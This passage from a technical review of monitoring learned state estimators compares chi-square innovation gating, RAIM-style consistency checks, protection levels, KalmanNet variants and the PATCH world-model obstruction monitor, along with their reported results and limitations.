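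This network doesn't output a covariance, so the filter uses noise levels tuned on simulated trajectories. The standard deviation for the rotation is 1.64°. For the direction of movement, the noise depends on how far the satellite has moved relative to its distance. It is about 6° when this ratio corresponds to an angle of 5°, and about 20° when the angle is 1°.

The filter applies three different rules to its measurements. The last column shows how often each rule would affect good measurements if the noise model were exactly right, calculated from the chi-square distribution:

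| Measurement | Limit on the NIS | Action above the limit | Good measurements affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the previous image | 99% point | Increase the assumed noise | About 1% |
| Track of one feature over 4 to 12 images | Half the 95% point | Reject | 35% to 75% |
| Comparison with a much older image | 40 | Reject | About 1 in 100 million |

The limit for feature tracks came from trial and error in simulations. Either the true errors are usually much smaller than the assumed 3 pixels, or the filter discards many good tracks. In both cases the limit is a tuning constant and can no longer be read as a false-alarm probability.

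The limit of 40 is deliberately loose. The comparison with an older image is meant to correct accumulated orientation errors. When the filter has drifted, a correct measurement produces a large innovation, so a strict gate would reject the measurement that could correct the drift. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether to trust the measurement or the prediction.

The main test used rendered images of eleven satellites that were absent from the training data, with 50 simulated runs for each. For ten of them, the median orientation error was 2.5°, and the median error in the relative orbit was 0.9 percent of the distance. The orbit figure excludes scale errors, because a single camera can't determine the overall scale. The eleventh satellite, SMART-1, is covered in dark foil that reflects very little light. Only 32 percent of its runs converged, and the median orientation error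 was 45°. The filter was also overconfident in these runs, even though all the gates were active. Its squared orientation errors were typically about 130 times as large as its covariance implied.

An ablation study removed parts of the system one at a time. Without feature tracks, the share of runs that met the accuracy target fell from 99.5 to 67 percent, and without comparisons to older images it fell to 70 percent. But no variant removed the gates, so this study doesn't isolate their benefit either.

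Francesch Huc and D'Amico also tested the network without the filter on the laboratory images of Tango. Its median rotation errors were 4.8° and 2.2° on the two trajectories, both above the 1.64° that the filter assumes. On the harder trajectory, half of the image pairs had too few matching features to give a measurement, and more than a quarter of the remaining direction estimates pointed nearly opposite to the true direction. With the present noise settings, the innovations on real images would probably be too large from the start. Francesch Huc and D'Amico say closing this gap is necessary before flight.

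### Rejecting measurements with a high stated uncertainty

*Reformulating AI-based Multi-Object Relative State Estimation for Aleatoric Uncertainty-based Outlier Rejection* (Jantos, Delama and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with and without a test. In its simulations, a moving camera with motion sensors locates itself relative to household objects such as a mug and a cracker box. A network estimates each object's position and orientation and outputs a variance for every component. An extended Kalman filter combines these estimates with the motion data.

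Their alternative to the chi-square test rejects a measurement when the network's reported standard deviation exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 centimetres for position or 10° for orientation. It doesn't use the innovation. This suits objects like the mug. When the handle is out of sight, the network can't determine which way the mug is facing, and both the orientation error and the reported uncertainty rise. The position estimate remains good, so Jantos and colleagues also tried rejecting position and orientation separately.

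For that to work, an error in one part must not affect the other. An earlier version of the filter converted each measurement into the camera's position as seen from the object, which mixed orientation errors into the position. In 100 simulations with noise of 1 centimetre and 10°, that version had a mean position error of 2.2 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the version that used the network's output directly.

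They then ran the filter on ten simulated trajectories with every combination of covariance and test:

| Covariance | Rejection test | Runs that diverged | Mean position error of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 4 | 61 cm |
| Fixed | Chi-square, whole measurement | 0 | 19 cm |
| Fixed | Chi-square, separate parts | 0 | 18 cm |
| Reported | None | 3 | 31 cm |
| Reported | Chi-square, whole measurement | 0 | 15 cm |
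| Reported | Chi-square, separate parts | 1 | 12 cm |
| Reported | Stated uncertainty, whole measurement | 3 | 15 cm |
| Reported | Stated uncertainty, separate parts | 0 | 11 cm |

With the fixed covariance, the chi-square test prevented all four divergences. On the six trajectories where the filter did not diverge even without the test, adding it cut the mean error from 61 to 25 centimetres.

The case for stated uncertainty over chi-square is weaker. The averages leave out runs that diverged, so the fairest comparison of the two methods that test the parts of a measurement separately uses the nine trajectories on which neither diverged. On these, the mean error was 10.8 centimetres for stated uncertainty and 12.0 for chi-square, and stated uncertainty did better on six. With so few trajectories, this difference could easily be due to chance. Rejecting whole measurements by stated uncertainty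 was risky because it left the filter with only motion data for long stretches.

These trajectories also contained little distribution shift, because the same simulator produced the training and test images. The network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, as with the hidden handle. It doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what it has learned. A network can therefore give a wrong estimate with low uncertainty for an unfamiliar image, and a limit on that uncertainty wouldn't reject it. The innovation test at least checks the estimate against other evidence, the filter's prediction. A monitor could use both tests, but the study didn't try them together.

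### Checking many outputs against one geometry

If a network outputs several quantities from one image, we can check them against one another without a motion model. Suppose the robot's network estimates the distance to an obstacle twice, once from its top edge and once from its bottom edge, each with an error variance of 1. If the estimates are 10 and 14 metres, the best single distance is 12 metres, which leaves two residuals of 2 metres whose squares sum to 8. Fitting the distance uses up one of the two degrees of freedom, so the 1 percent threshold is 6.63 and the test raises an alarm. If both estimates are 4 metres too long, the test raises no alarm because they agree with each other.

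Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle in receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to detect faulty signals. When a receiver picks up more satellites than it needs, it can check whether all the signals are consistent with one position. Valentin and colleagues adapted this to landing aircraft. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in an image, and the true coordinates of those corners are known. A solver then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the four image points, giving more weight to points with a smaller reported standard deviation. The monitor uses this estimate to project the known corners back into the image and computes the residuals between them and the network's points. The test statistic is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its reported variance.

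K points give 2K image coordinates, and the fit has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The statistic therefore has a chi-square distribution with 2K − 6 degrees of freedom if the errors are Gaussian and the reported variances are right. Four corners give two degrees of freedom, for which the 1 percent threshold is 9.21. On average the fit absorbs three quarters of the normalised squared error, leaving a quarter for the test. Eight points would give ten degrees of freedom, and the fit would absorb three eighths of the error.

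In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The four points then outlined a shorter runway than the real one, and no viewpoint would make the real runway match that shape. The best fit left large residuals, so the test rejected all four points.

To see whether this works in general, Valentin and colleagues computed the statistic on validation images, where it closely followed the theoretical chi-square distribution. They then shifted the reference points to imitate the 184-metre error in every image and recomputed the statistic for the same predictions. The new values were clearly separated from the normal ones, so the test can catch a gross error of this kind. However, the artificial faults kept the small standard deviations that the network had produced for ordinary images. An image that causes real prediction errors might also increase the network's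 estimated uncertainty, which would make the fault harder to detect.

The images were also fairly easy. They came from the public dataset LARD, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes its limitations. LARD's synthetic images all came from Google Earth Studio, which, like other virtual globes, can't simulate clouds or changing weather. The dataset covered only airports with a single runway, whereas airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic. Parallel runways would be hard for the RAIM test, since a network that located all four corners of the wrong runway would pass if the two runways had the same dimensions. The new version has about 110,000 images from five sources and includes airports with several runways, but it still assumes optimal weather.

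Bougacha and colleagues also found that the public database of runway corners they started from was usually off by a few metres, and by more where maintenance crews had renewed the markings. The RAIM test assumes that these coordinates are exact, so outdated coordinates could trigger an alarm even when the network is right.

The RAIM test complements the innovation test because it doesn't use a prediction. It therefore works on the first image and is unaffected by filter drift. If the innovations are large but the points fit one geometry well, the filter's prediction may be wrong, or all the points may share an error. If the points don't fit any geometry, the motion model isn't the cause, and the network or the map is more likely to be.

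### Protection levels

Passing the RAIM test doesn't guarantee an accurate position, because a moderate error in one corner may leave residuals too small to detect. Aviation standards therefore also require a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. The crew may use the system only if the protection level is below the alert limit, which is the largest error that is safe for the operation. Otherwise the system signals that it is unavailable, and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

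Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derive such bounds for the runway system, with a separate one for each component of position and orientation:

protection level = g λ + k σ

The first term covers a missed fault. Its factor λ is the residual size, in units of the residual's expected spread, at which the probability of missing a fault falls to the permitted level. The slope g is the error a fault causes in the estimate divided by the residual it leaves. The second term covers ordinary noise. Its factor σ is the standard deviation of the estimated component, and k depends on how small the remaining risk must be. For each possible fault, the calculation finds the direction with the largest slope, then keeps the worst result across faults.

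A fault of f metres in one of the robot's two distance estimates shifts their average by f/2 and leaves a residual of length f/√2, so g is 0.71. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and may miss a fault one time in a thousand, λ is 2.58 + 3.09 = 5.67, and the first term is 4.0 metres. If ordinary noise may also exceed its allowance one time in a thousand, the second term is 3.29 × 0.71 = 2.3 metres. The protection level is therefore 6.3 metres, even though the average has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres when nothing is wrong. A third independent estimate would lower the protection level to about 4.4 metres.

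The bound also scales with the network's reported uncertainty. If the reported standard deviations are all 20 percent too small, so is the protection level, which means the network's calibration affects the system's safety.

Bruvik and colleagues limit how many corners may be faulty at once. If every corner could be wrong by any amount, the protection level would be infinite, because some combinations of errors exactly match a different aircraft position. Determining the position and orientation takes at least three good corners, so with four corners, the protection level covers only one faulty corner at a time.

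That excludes the 184-metre example, in which both corners at the far end were wrong. The RAIM test detected that error, but the protection level doesn't cover other faults that affect two corners, and some of them would leave almost no residual. Using more points would extend the coverage. Taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument would also extend it, because only three unknowns would remain and four corners would be enough to allow for two faulty ones.

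Bruvik and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with a runway case study. The probability attached to a protection level depends partly on how often faults occur. For satellites, this rate comes from years of monitoring data. No such record exists for neural networks, so Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability, and leave measuring the real rates to future work. Independence is doubtful, since a misread runway edge or a patch of glare can easily affect two corners at once. The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise and uses a linear approximation of the camera geometry.

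For now, the protection levels are best read as conditional bounds on how much error one bad corner could cause without being detected. The stated probabilities are hard to check directly, because supporting even a risk of one in a million with 95 percent confidence would take about three million independent approaches without a violation.

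## Filters whose gain is learned

All the filters so far compute the gain from the Kalman equations. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) introduced a filter that keeps the prediction and the innovation but computes the gain with a recurrent neural network. The network takes as input the innovation and other recent differences, such as the last correction to the state, and is trained on recordings that include the true state.

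In a simulated linear system, a KalmanNet trained on runs of 20 steps had a mean squared error within 0.01 decibels (about 0.2%) of the optimal Kalman filter's on runs of 200 steps.

KalmanNet can also compensate for a wrong model. In one simulation, Revach and colleagues rotated the measurements by 1° relative to the filter's measurement equation. At the lowest noise level, this raised the error of an extended Kalman filter from −40 to −19 dB, while KalmanNet's error was −34 dB. But KalmanNet still predicted each measurement with the unrotated equation, so its innovations can contain a systematic error even when its state estimates are good. Innovations that depart from theory may therefore be normal for this filter.

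### What is lost without S

Standard KalmanNet computes neither P nor S. Revach and colleagues also tried a network with three memory units meant to track Q, P and S, but training doesn't force their contents to equal those matrices. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* cites an earlier evaluation which found that the contents can't be used directly as covariances.

Without S, a monitor can't compute the NIS or apply its chi-square threshold. Suppose the robot starts with a predicted variance of 100. S is then 101, and a first innovation of 10 metres gives an NIS of about 1, which is ordinary. Once the filter has settled, S is 2 and the same innovation gives an NIS of 50. A monitor that has only the innovation's length would treat both innovations the same.

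Without the NIS, a filter also has no gate to reject bad measurements. In *Unscented KalmanNet*, Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) simulated a radar tracking a turning target, with large extra errors in 10 percent of the measurements. On the clean measurements, KalmanNet's position error was 53 metres, compared with 90 metres for an unscented Kalman filter. On the corrupted ones, KalmanNet's error rose to 355 metres, the same as the raw radar position's, while the unscented filter's rose to 115 metres. KalmanNet had learned to follow the radar closely and had no way to reject a bad reading.

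A monitor can still test the sample autocorrelation of the innovations, which doesn't require the innovation covariance S, and can set thresholds for the raw innovations from nominal data. However, KalmanNet's gain depends on the measurements, so the formulas that link correlations to noise variances under a fixed gain no longer apply.

It is sometimes possible to work back from the gain to S. *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) shows how to recover the covariance of the state error from KalmanNet's gain when the measurement model is known. The method needs at least as many measurements as state variables, which rules out a filter that tracks position and velocity from position alone. The robot meets this condition. Its optimal gain is P/(P + R), so

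S = R/(1 − K)

With R = 1 and K = 0.5, this gives the correct value of 2. After a shift, the result depends on how the learned gain responds. Suppose that the gain adapts perfectly while the monitor still assumes that R is 1:

| Change | Learned gain | Recovered S | Actual innovation variance | Mean NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Sensor variance quadruples | 0.30 | 1.42 | 5.69 | 4 |
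| Process variance quadruples | 0.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 1 |

The fog is easier to detect than with a fixed gain, which gave a mean NIS of 3. But the test can no longer detect that the obstacle is moving more erratically, because the gain has adjusted to the change.

A simpler option is to run an ordinary Kalman filter on the same measurements, purely as a monitor. This takes little computation and makes all the classical tests usable again. But an alarm would then mean only that the data no longer fit the ordinary filter's model. It would not show whether KalmanNet was handling the change well.

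### A network that estimates the filter's error

*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, from July 2026, addresses that problem with a second network, CPDNet. CPDNet uses KalmanNet's recent innovations to estimate how wrong KalmanNet's current state estimate is. The full system, CASA-KalmanNet, uses this error estimate to control how strongly KalmanNet retrains itself during operation.

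The first step converts each innovation into a score between 0 and 1:

z(t) = tanh(γ (σ(‖ν(t)‖) − 0.5))

Here ‖ν‖ is the innovation's length, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function, and γ is a constant the designer chooses. With γ = 4, the robot's typical innovation of 1.4 metres scores 0.84, and its typical innovation of 2.4 metres in the fog scores 0.93. An innovation of 6 metres scores 0.963, and no innovation can score above 0.964.

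This squashing stops a single outlier from dominating, but it makes the score depend on the units. If the robot measured distance in centimetres, nearly every innovation would score 0.964 and the scores would carry almost no information. Dividing by S would avoid this, but according to the paper, S can't be obtained when the noise covariances are unknown and changing. The score also discards the innovation's sign, so CPDNet can't check whether successive innovations have the same sign.

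CPDNet then passes a window of the most recent scores through a small recurrent network and an output layer, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The window's length affects the usual trade-off between false alarms and delay.

The researchers first train a KalmanNet on runs without any change, then freeze it and apply it to runs in which the noise or the model changes partway through. Since they know the true states in these runs, they can compute KalmanNet's error at every step. They squash this error with the formula used for the innovations and train CPDNet to reproduce the result. CPDNet's output should therefore stay low as long as KalmanNet's estimates stay accurate, whereas a CUSUM accumulates evidence of a change whether or not the change does any harm.

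In operation, CPDNet's output p sets the learning rate η, which is the step size of the online update:

η = ε × max(p − threshold, 0)

KalmanNet's weights are updated only above the threshold, by one gradient step that reduces the squared innovation, with a penalty on large weights. The updated KalmanNet then computes the gain for the current measurement. The update uses the innovation instead of the state error because the true state is unknown. This is a weakness because a filter can predict its measurements very well and still estimate the state badly, as in the robot corridor example. Each update also changes the filter whose innovations CPDNet was trained on.

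### Results for CPDNet and CASA-KalmanNet

The researchers first compared CPDNet's output with KalmanNet's squashed error in a simulation where the filter estimates a target's position, velocity and acceleration from position measurements. The mean squared discrepancy ranged from −26.3 dB, when the process noise covariance rose a hundredfold, to −17.9 dB, when they scaled the motion or measurement matrix by 0.95. These are typical discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 1. They seem small, but there is no baseline for comparison, and a constant output could do nearly as well if KalmanNet's squashed error varies little within a run.

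The next experiments tested the whole system on the same kind of target. They included a standard Kalman filter that received the new parameters at the moment of the change. These are the position errors in dB when the measurement noise variance was 1 before any change:

| Change | Kalman filter with the new parameters | KalmanNet | CASA-KalmanNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise, abrupt | −17.9 | −6.4 | −11.4 |
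| Process noise, gradual | −23.1 | 4.1 | −13.4 |
| Measurement noise, abrupt | −22.2 | 24.1 | −13.0 |
| Measurement noise, gradual | −18.5 | −2.2 | −12.7 |
| Motion matrix rotated | −26.5 | −6.8 | −11.6 |
| Measurement matrix rotated | −23.6 | −8.0 | −15.3 |

CASA-KalmanNet beat KalmanNet in every row, but its mean squared error was still about 4 to 31 times that of the fully informed Kalman filter. KalmanNet was a weak baseline in some rows. In one, at a higher noise level, its mean squared error was 61 dB, or more than a million, so at least some runs must have diverged.

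A fairer comparison is with a Kalman filter that isn't given the new process noise level. When the noise jumped, CASA-KalmanNet's error was −8.7 dB, compared with −4.8 dB for that filter and −5.3 dB for KalmanNet.

The most favourable results come from the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system of three equations derived from a model of atmospheric convection. The filters started with the right parameters, and the process noise then changed unannounced. With a measurement noise variance of 0.01 (20 dB in the paper's notation), the errors were:

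| Filter | Error (dB) |
|---|---|
| CASA-KalmanNet | −14.18 |
| KalmanNet with an update at every step | −11.05 |
| Extended Kalman filter | −5.91 |
| KalmanNet | −5.08 |

CASA-KalmanNet's mean squared error was less than a sixth of the extended Kalman filter's. But KalmanNet with constant updates and no CPDNet achieved about two thirds of CASA-KalmanNet's decibel improvement over plain KalmanNet. When the filters also started with wrong parameters, CPDNet's contribution shrank to 0.4 dB.

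The absolute error is also less impressive. In the first Lorenz test, the sensors measured all three coordinates directly. If they did so here as well, using each raw measurement as the estimate would give a summed squared error of about 0.03, or −15.2 dB, which is slightly better than CASA-KalmanNet's. The online updates removed much of the error caused by the change, but the filter would still be no better than the raw measurements. In the first test, an extended Kalman filter with full knowledge of the model reached −23.2 dB.

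The last experiment used the recorded path of a real ground robot. The position measurements were synthetic, and their noise variance rose from 0.01 to 5 halfway through each test window. CASA-KalmanNet had an error of −10.4 dB, compared with −4.2 dB for a Kalman filter with the old settings, −1.1 dB for constant updating and 9.1 dB for plain KalmanNet. It made 10,705 updates, while constant updating made 22,200.

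Half of the steps came after the change, so one would expect roughly 10,705 updates if CPDNet triggered them at nearly every step after the change and almost none before it. Random updates at half of all steps would give about the same number. The paper doesn't report how the updates were split, and it gives no detection delay or false-alarm rate for any experiment. It also doesn't test a CUSUM or a simple threshold on the innovation's length in place of CPDNet, though either should detect a 500-fold jump almost at once. The results are decent evidence that selective updating beats constant updating, but little evidence of how well CPDNet works as an alarm.

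The range of shifts was also narrow. CPDNet was trained on separate runs containing each type of change it was tested on, so it never faced an unfamiliar type. Each run contained a single change. The paper acknowledges that CPDNet may miss a drift that is much slower than its window, and that the innovation is informative only if the motion and measurement equations are roughly right. For a camera network that meets an unforeseen kind of image, the lack of tests on unfamiliar changes matters most, because nobody can record labelled examples of a shift they haven't thought of.

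### Learned filters that output a covariance

Other researchers have tried to add covariance estimates back to KalmanNet. For the NIS test to work again, S must match the covariance of the innovations in normal operation and must not grow in response to the innovation being tested.

*Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) adds a second recurrent network that helps compute P⁺, the covariance of the updated estimate's error. Both networks train with the same kind of likelihood loss as the runway network. In simulations with heavy-tailed measurement noise, the average squared state error, normalised by P⁺, ranged from 1.9 to 2.2 across five noise levels, where the correct value for two state variables is 2. For an earlier design, Cholesky KalmanNet, it ranged from 3.2 to 27.

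This check requires the true state, so it can't run during operation. The filter also doesn't output S. For the robot, we could derive S from the other outputs, because an optimal gain implies S = P⁺/(K(1 − K)), which again gives 2. But both K and P⁺ would have to stay accurate after a shift.

In a second paper, *Recursive KalmanNet*, Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025) found that P⁺ became too small after a jump in measurement noise. They trained one filter on runs whose measurement noise had a constant standard deviation of either 0.6 or 1.5, then tested it on runs where the standard deviation jumped from 0.35 to 1.75. The normalised error averaged 1.4 shortly before the jump and 3.3 shortly after it, so the filter went from overstating its uncertainty to understating it. The gain still fell towards the right level, even though no training run had contained a jump. A monitor could perhaps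 use such a fall to detect shift, but Falcon and colleagues didn't test this.

*Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) instead samples the network's parameters repeatedly and uses the spread of the resulting state estimates as the covariance. When Ko and Shafieezadeh tested it on 11 real drone flights, its 95 percent confidence regions contained the true state only 54 percent of the time.

*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, by contrast, trains a network to output S directly. Its filter uses radar, lidar and cameras to track road users. On two public driving datasets, only 60 to 66 percent of the NIS values for position fell inside the central 90 percent of the chi-square distribution. On the one dataset with radar data, 39 percent of the NIS values for velocity did.

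Most of the misses were probably on the low side. On the dataset with radar, the mean NIS for position was 0.59 after the largest 5 percent of values were removed, whereas a correct filter would give 1.68. S was therefore much too large, and a standard upper threshold would have been slow to react to a real fault. Two conventional filters, which the researchers had not tuned intensively, did better on some of these measures and worse on others. The learned S could still help scale the innovations, but the alarm threshold would have to come from nominal data.

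Ko and Shafieezadeh's own filter, Unscented KalmanNet, keeps the unscented Kalman filter's equations and computes S at every step. One network estimates Q and R, and another makes a limited correction to the gain. On the drone flights, its 95 percent regions contained the true state 91 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the standard unscented filter.

The design greatly improves the state covariance but undermines the NIS test. The network that estimates R takes the current innovation as an input, and it can raise each variance to as much as 50 times its baseline. For the robot, an innovation of 6 metres normally gives an NIS of 18. If the network responds by raising R from 1 to 17, S becomes 18 and the NIS falls to 2. Training also pushes the average NIS towards its nominal value. A monitor for this filter would work better if it computed a separate S from the baseline R or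 checked for unusually large estimates of R.

*Schur-Neural KF* (2026) comes closest to restoring the classical test. It adds learned corrections to an extended Kalman filter while preserving the statistical meaning of the innovation. On 1,500 simulated runs of a wheeled vehicle, the mean NIS was 1.945, against a nominal 2, and the 95 and 99 percent chi-square limits contained 95.4 and 99.1 percent of the values. A version that corrected only the gain had a mean NIS of 1.42.

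The study also used the innovations to reject faulty bearing measurements and reported false-alarm rates. The faults were errors of 9 to 11 standard deviations, or about 15 to 19 degrees, which any reasonable gate should catch. A harder test is whether S stays accurate when the noise or the motion changes, and Recursive KalmanNet's covariance failed that test.

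## Prediction errors of learned world models and robot policies

Nobody can write down a motion model for a robot arm that folds towels, because no short state vector describes the towel, the table, the arm and everything else the camera sees. A neural network can instead learn to predict what the camera will see next from recent images and the robot's actions. Researchers call such a network a world model, and a monitor can use its prediction errors much as it would use a Kalman filter's innovations.

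World models usually predict a latent representation of the image rather than the image itself. For example, a slight movement of a patterned towel changes thousands of pixels, and most of those changes don't matter.

### Scoring a predicted latent

For each component z of the next latent, a probabilistic world model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When the next image arrives, an encoder network converts it into the actual latent. The monitor then computes the negative log-likelihood, which served as the training loss for the runway network:

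(z − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ + constant

The first term is half the NIS of that component, with the network's σ² in place of S. The NIS has no equivalent of the second term. Ignoring the constant, an error of 1 with σ = 1 gives a score of 0.5. An error of 4 with σ = 4 gives the same NIS of 1 but a score of 1.9, which is about the score for an error of 2 with σ = 1.

The score therefore rises with the network's uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is justified. This helps in fog, where the NIS stays normal if the network correctly outputs a higher variance. But the score also rises in normal situations that are hard to predict.

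*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction error and predicted uncertainty (σ) separately, using data from a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Average σ correctly classified 92.0 percent of runs as normal or failed, compared with 87.9 percent for prediction error. The test set had 16 runs, so the difference is less than one run. Ward and colleagues suggest that a high σ is less likely to occur by chance than a prediction that happens to match an unfamiliar image. However, the network computes σ before the new image arrives, so a monitor that uses σ alone doesn't test an innovation. σ also rose during ordinary attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data.

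### What carries over from the Kalman filter

A trained network's errors need not be white or Gaussian. For example, all the traffic forecasters that Zambon and Alippi tested on real data failed a whiteness test. Training matches the variance σ² to the mean squared error only on average over the training data.

The components of a latent are also usually correlated, but most world models output only a σ for each component and no covariances. Suppose a latent has 128 components with Gaussian errors and correct variances. If the errors are independent, the average NIS per component exceeds 1.31 in 1 percent of normal frames. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it exceeds 1.31 in about 20 percent. A chi-square threshold set for 1 percent false alarms would then produce about 20 times as many, too many to be useful, even though every σ is correct.

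Calibration on nominal data still works if new runs resemble the recorded ones. Because neighbouring frames are correlated, Ward and colleagues smooth the scores within each run and calibrate on the highest value per run. They set each threshold from only seven normal runs, too few to support a false-alarm rate below 12.5 percent per run. *Foresight* (2026) trains a failure detector on the latents that a world model predicts, and this detector also depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones. *Foresight* also notes that large world models may be too slow for tasks that need fast reactions.

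In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) use both predicted uncertainty and data from normal runs to monitor a world model that tracks a small robotic crane through cameras. The monitor divides each prediction error by the predicted σ, averages the results over a window, and measures how far this average is from the same average in ten normal runs. The comparison with normal runs corrects for any σ that is consistently too large or too small. Another network estimates properties of the crane, such as motor strength, and the monitor checks whether these have changed.

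Beddow and colleagues give the world model the estimate of these properties from normal operation. If it used the latest estimate, its predictions would adjust to a weakening motor and the errors would shrink. They tested the system on 240 real runs, of which 40 included a collision and 120 a slowed or stopped motor. It classified anomalies 26 percent better than the strongest alternative with noisy camera data, but only 3 percent better with accurate motion-capture data. The researchers excluded runs with blocked sensors or a payload out of view, so the results don't cover perception failures.

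It is possible to keep a real S if the learned part is simple enough. Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*, do this for a drone that carries an arm. A neural network, frozen after training, converts the recent motion into a feature vector φ. A linear layer then predicts the error of a physics model from φ, and the system updates that layer's weights with Kalman-type equations. If P is the covariance of the weights for one output and σ² is the noise variance, then

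S = φ'Pφ + σ²

Yadav and colleagues' monitor divides the squared innovation by its predicted variance, S, limits the effect of outliers, and averages over time. It responds only when several outputs exceed their thresholds together. S is accurate only if the frozen features still describe the drone's behaviour, which is doubtful after a shift. Yadav and colleagues describe the monitor as "empirically calibrated rather than a formal hypothesis test".

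### How PATCH ignores harmless changes

Most visual changes in an open workspace are harmless, such as a cup placed at the edge of the table or a hand passing through the picture. In *PATCH*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor to stop a robot arm only when something stays in the arm's path. The monitor uses a fixed camera above a table with two arms. Each arm follows a policy, a network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. The policy plans in chunks of 100 actions, each covering about 3.3 seconds of movement.

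A frozen encoder divides the camera image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and represents each patch by 128 numbers. A small network predicts the mean and standard deviation of each number from the encoder's recent outputs, the wrist camera, the arm's state and its actions. A patch's score is its average negative log-likelihood under this prediction. Zhou and colleagues call the score the patch innovation, although it is a residual in this report's terminology. The monitor ignores scores below the 99.5th percentile of scores on the training data and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. If all patches share this threshold, an average of about 1.3 of the 256 patches exceed it in a normal frame, so the later steps have to remove many chance exceedances.

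The monitor corrects for the robot's own motion by discounting the scores of patches that the arm, the gripper and any held object will cover. It computes which patches these are from the arm's shape and planned movement.

**Restricting the test to the arm's path.** From the planned actions, the monitor calculates where the gripper will go, projects this path into the image and widens it. Zhou and colleagues call the result the projected execution corridor. The evidence in each patch is then

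evidence = corridor × (1 − own motion) × score

where the corridor and own-motion values lie between 0 and 1. A new cup outside the corridor gives no evidence, however unfamiliar it looks.

The monitor keeps a running average of the evidence. It raises an alarm only after a set number of consecutive active frames and clears it after a set number of quiet frames.

PATCH stores the predicted latent instead of the observed one wherever the score is high and the robot's own motion doesn't explain it. The network predicts from the last four latents, which cover about 0.13 seconds, so if PATCH stored only observed latents, the network's predictions would include a new obstacle after a few frames and the error would shrink. A Kalman filter absorbs the bias of a knocked lens in much the same way. With the substitution, the network keeps predicting an empty table, and the obstacle keeps producing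 a large error.

The same memory would keep treating a harmless permanent change inside the corridor as an obstacle. The own-motion filter also hides anything that overlaps the arm in the image. The corridor is a region of a flat image, so it doesn't show whether an object is tall enough for the arm to hit.

### Results for PATCH

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on 400 short windows from real runs, divided equally between towel folding with the right arm and cup placement with the left. A quarter of the windows showed a persistent obstruction in the corridor, the only case that should raise an alarm. The table gives the percentage of windows with an alarm:

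| Monitor | No change | Static change outside the corridor | Passing obstruction | Persistent obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar images | 1 | 78 | 90 | 99 |
| Unfamiliarity of the actions | 2 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| FIPER-style | 3 | 26 | 39 | 86 |
| Raw latent innovation | 9 | 12 | 97 | 98 |
| Raw latent innovation, corridor only | 5 | 4 | 91 | 97 |
| Learned prediction and corridor | 5 | 5 | 31 | 94 |
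| Full PATCH | 5 | 4 | 7 | 97 |

The raw latent innovation measures change in each patch without PATCH's learned prediction. It detects nearly every persistent obstruction, but it also reacts to nearly every passing one. The corridor removes most alarms about objects outside it, but not those raised when a hand passes through it. Learned prediction cuts the rate of those alarms from 91 to 31 percent. The own-motion filter, the accumulation and the memory together cut it to 7 percent, but the study didn't test these three separately. The version with learned prediction and a corridor did worse when an older image network replaced the frozen encoder, detecting only 84 percent of persistent obstructions and reacting to 42 percent of passing ones.

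The test's definition of a correct alarm closely matches PATCH's design, which puts the other monitors at a disadvantage. The test counts an alarm as wrong when a hand briefly enters the arm's path, though many operators would want the arm to stop at once. PATCH is better understood as a way to decide when a task needs help than as protection against collisions. PATCH also raised an alarm in one in twenty clean windows, more often than the three monitors whose thresholds came from separate clean runs.

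The researchers then connected the monitors to a set of rules called PATCH-Router. After an alarm, the arm holds its position and keeps hold of any object. If the arm is free and has a suitable skill, it clears the obstruction itself. Otherwise the other arm does so if it can, and a person is the last resort. Once the monitor finds the corridor clear, the original policy continues from where it stopped. Each monitor handled 20 disturbances:

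| Monitor | Correct alarm | Correct resumption | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER-style | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Large vision-language model | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| PATCH | 18 | 18 | 17 |

The difference between 17 and 6 completed tasks is too large to be due to chance. Most of the difference comes from recognising when the obstruction has gone, since all three monitors raised nearly the same number of correct alarms. The vision-language model, which answers questions about images, took almost three seconds per query, long enough for the arm to touch the obstacle. PATCH took 18 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for a camera that takes 30 images a second.

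These results cover two tasks on one table, with policies that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time without disturbances. In a demonstration, the system also ignored a new table mat and added clutter and reacted to an unfamiliar obstacle, a piece of foam paper, but the paper gives no error rates for this. The corridor requires accurate calibration between arm and camera, and a moving camera or a large change of viewpoint would break it.

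### Monitors that use the policy's own outputs

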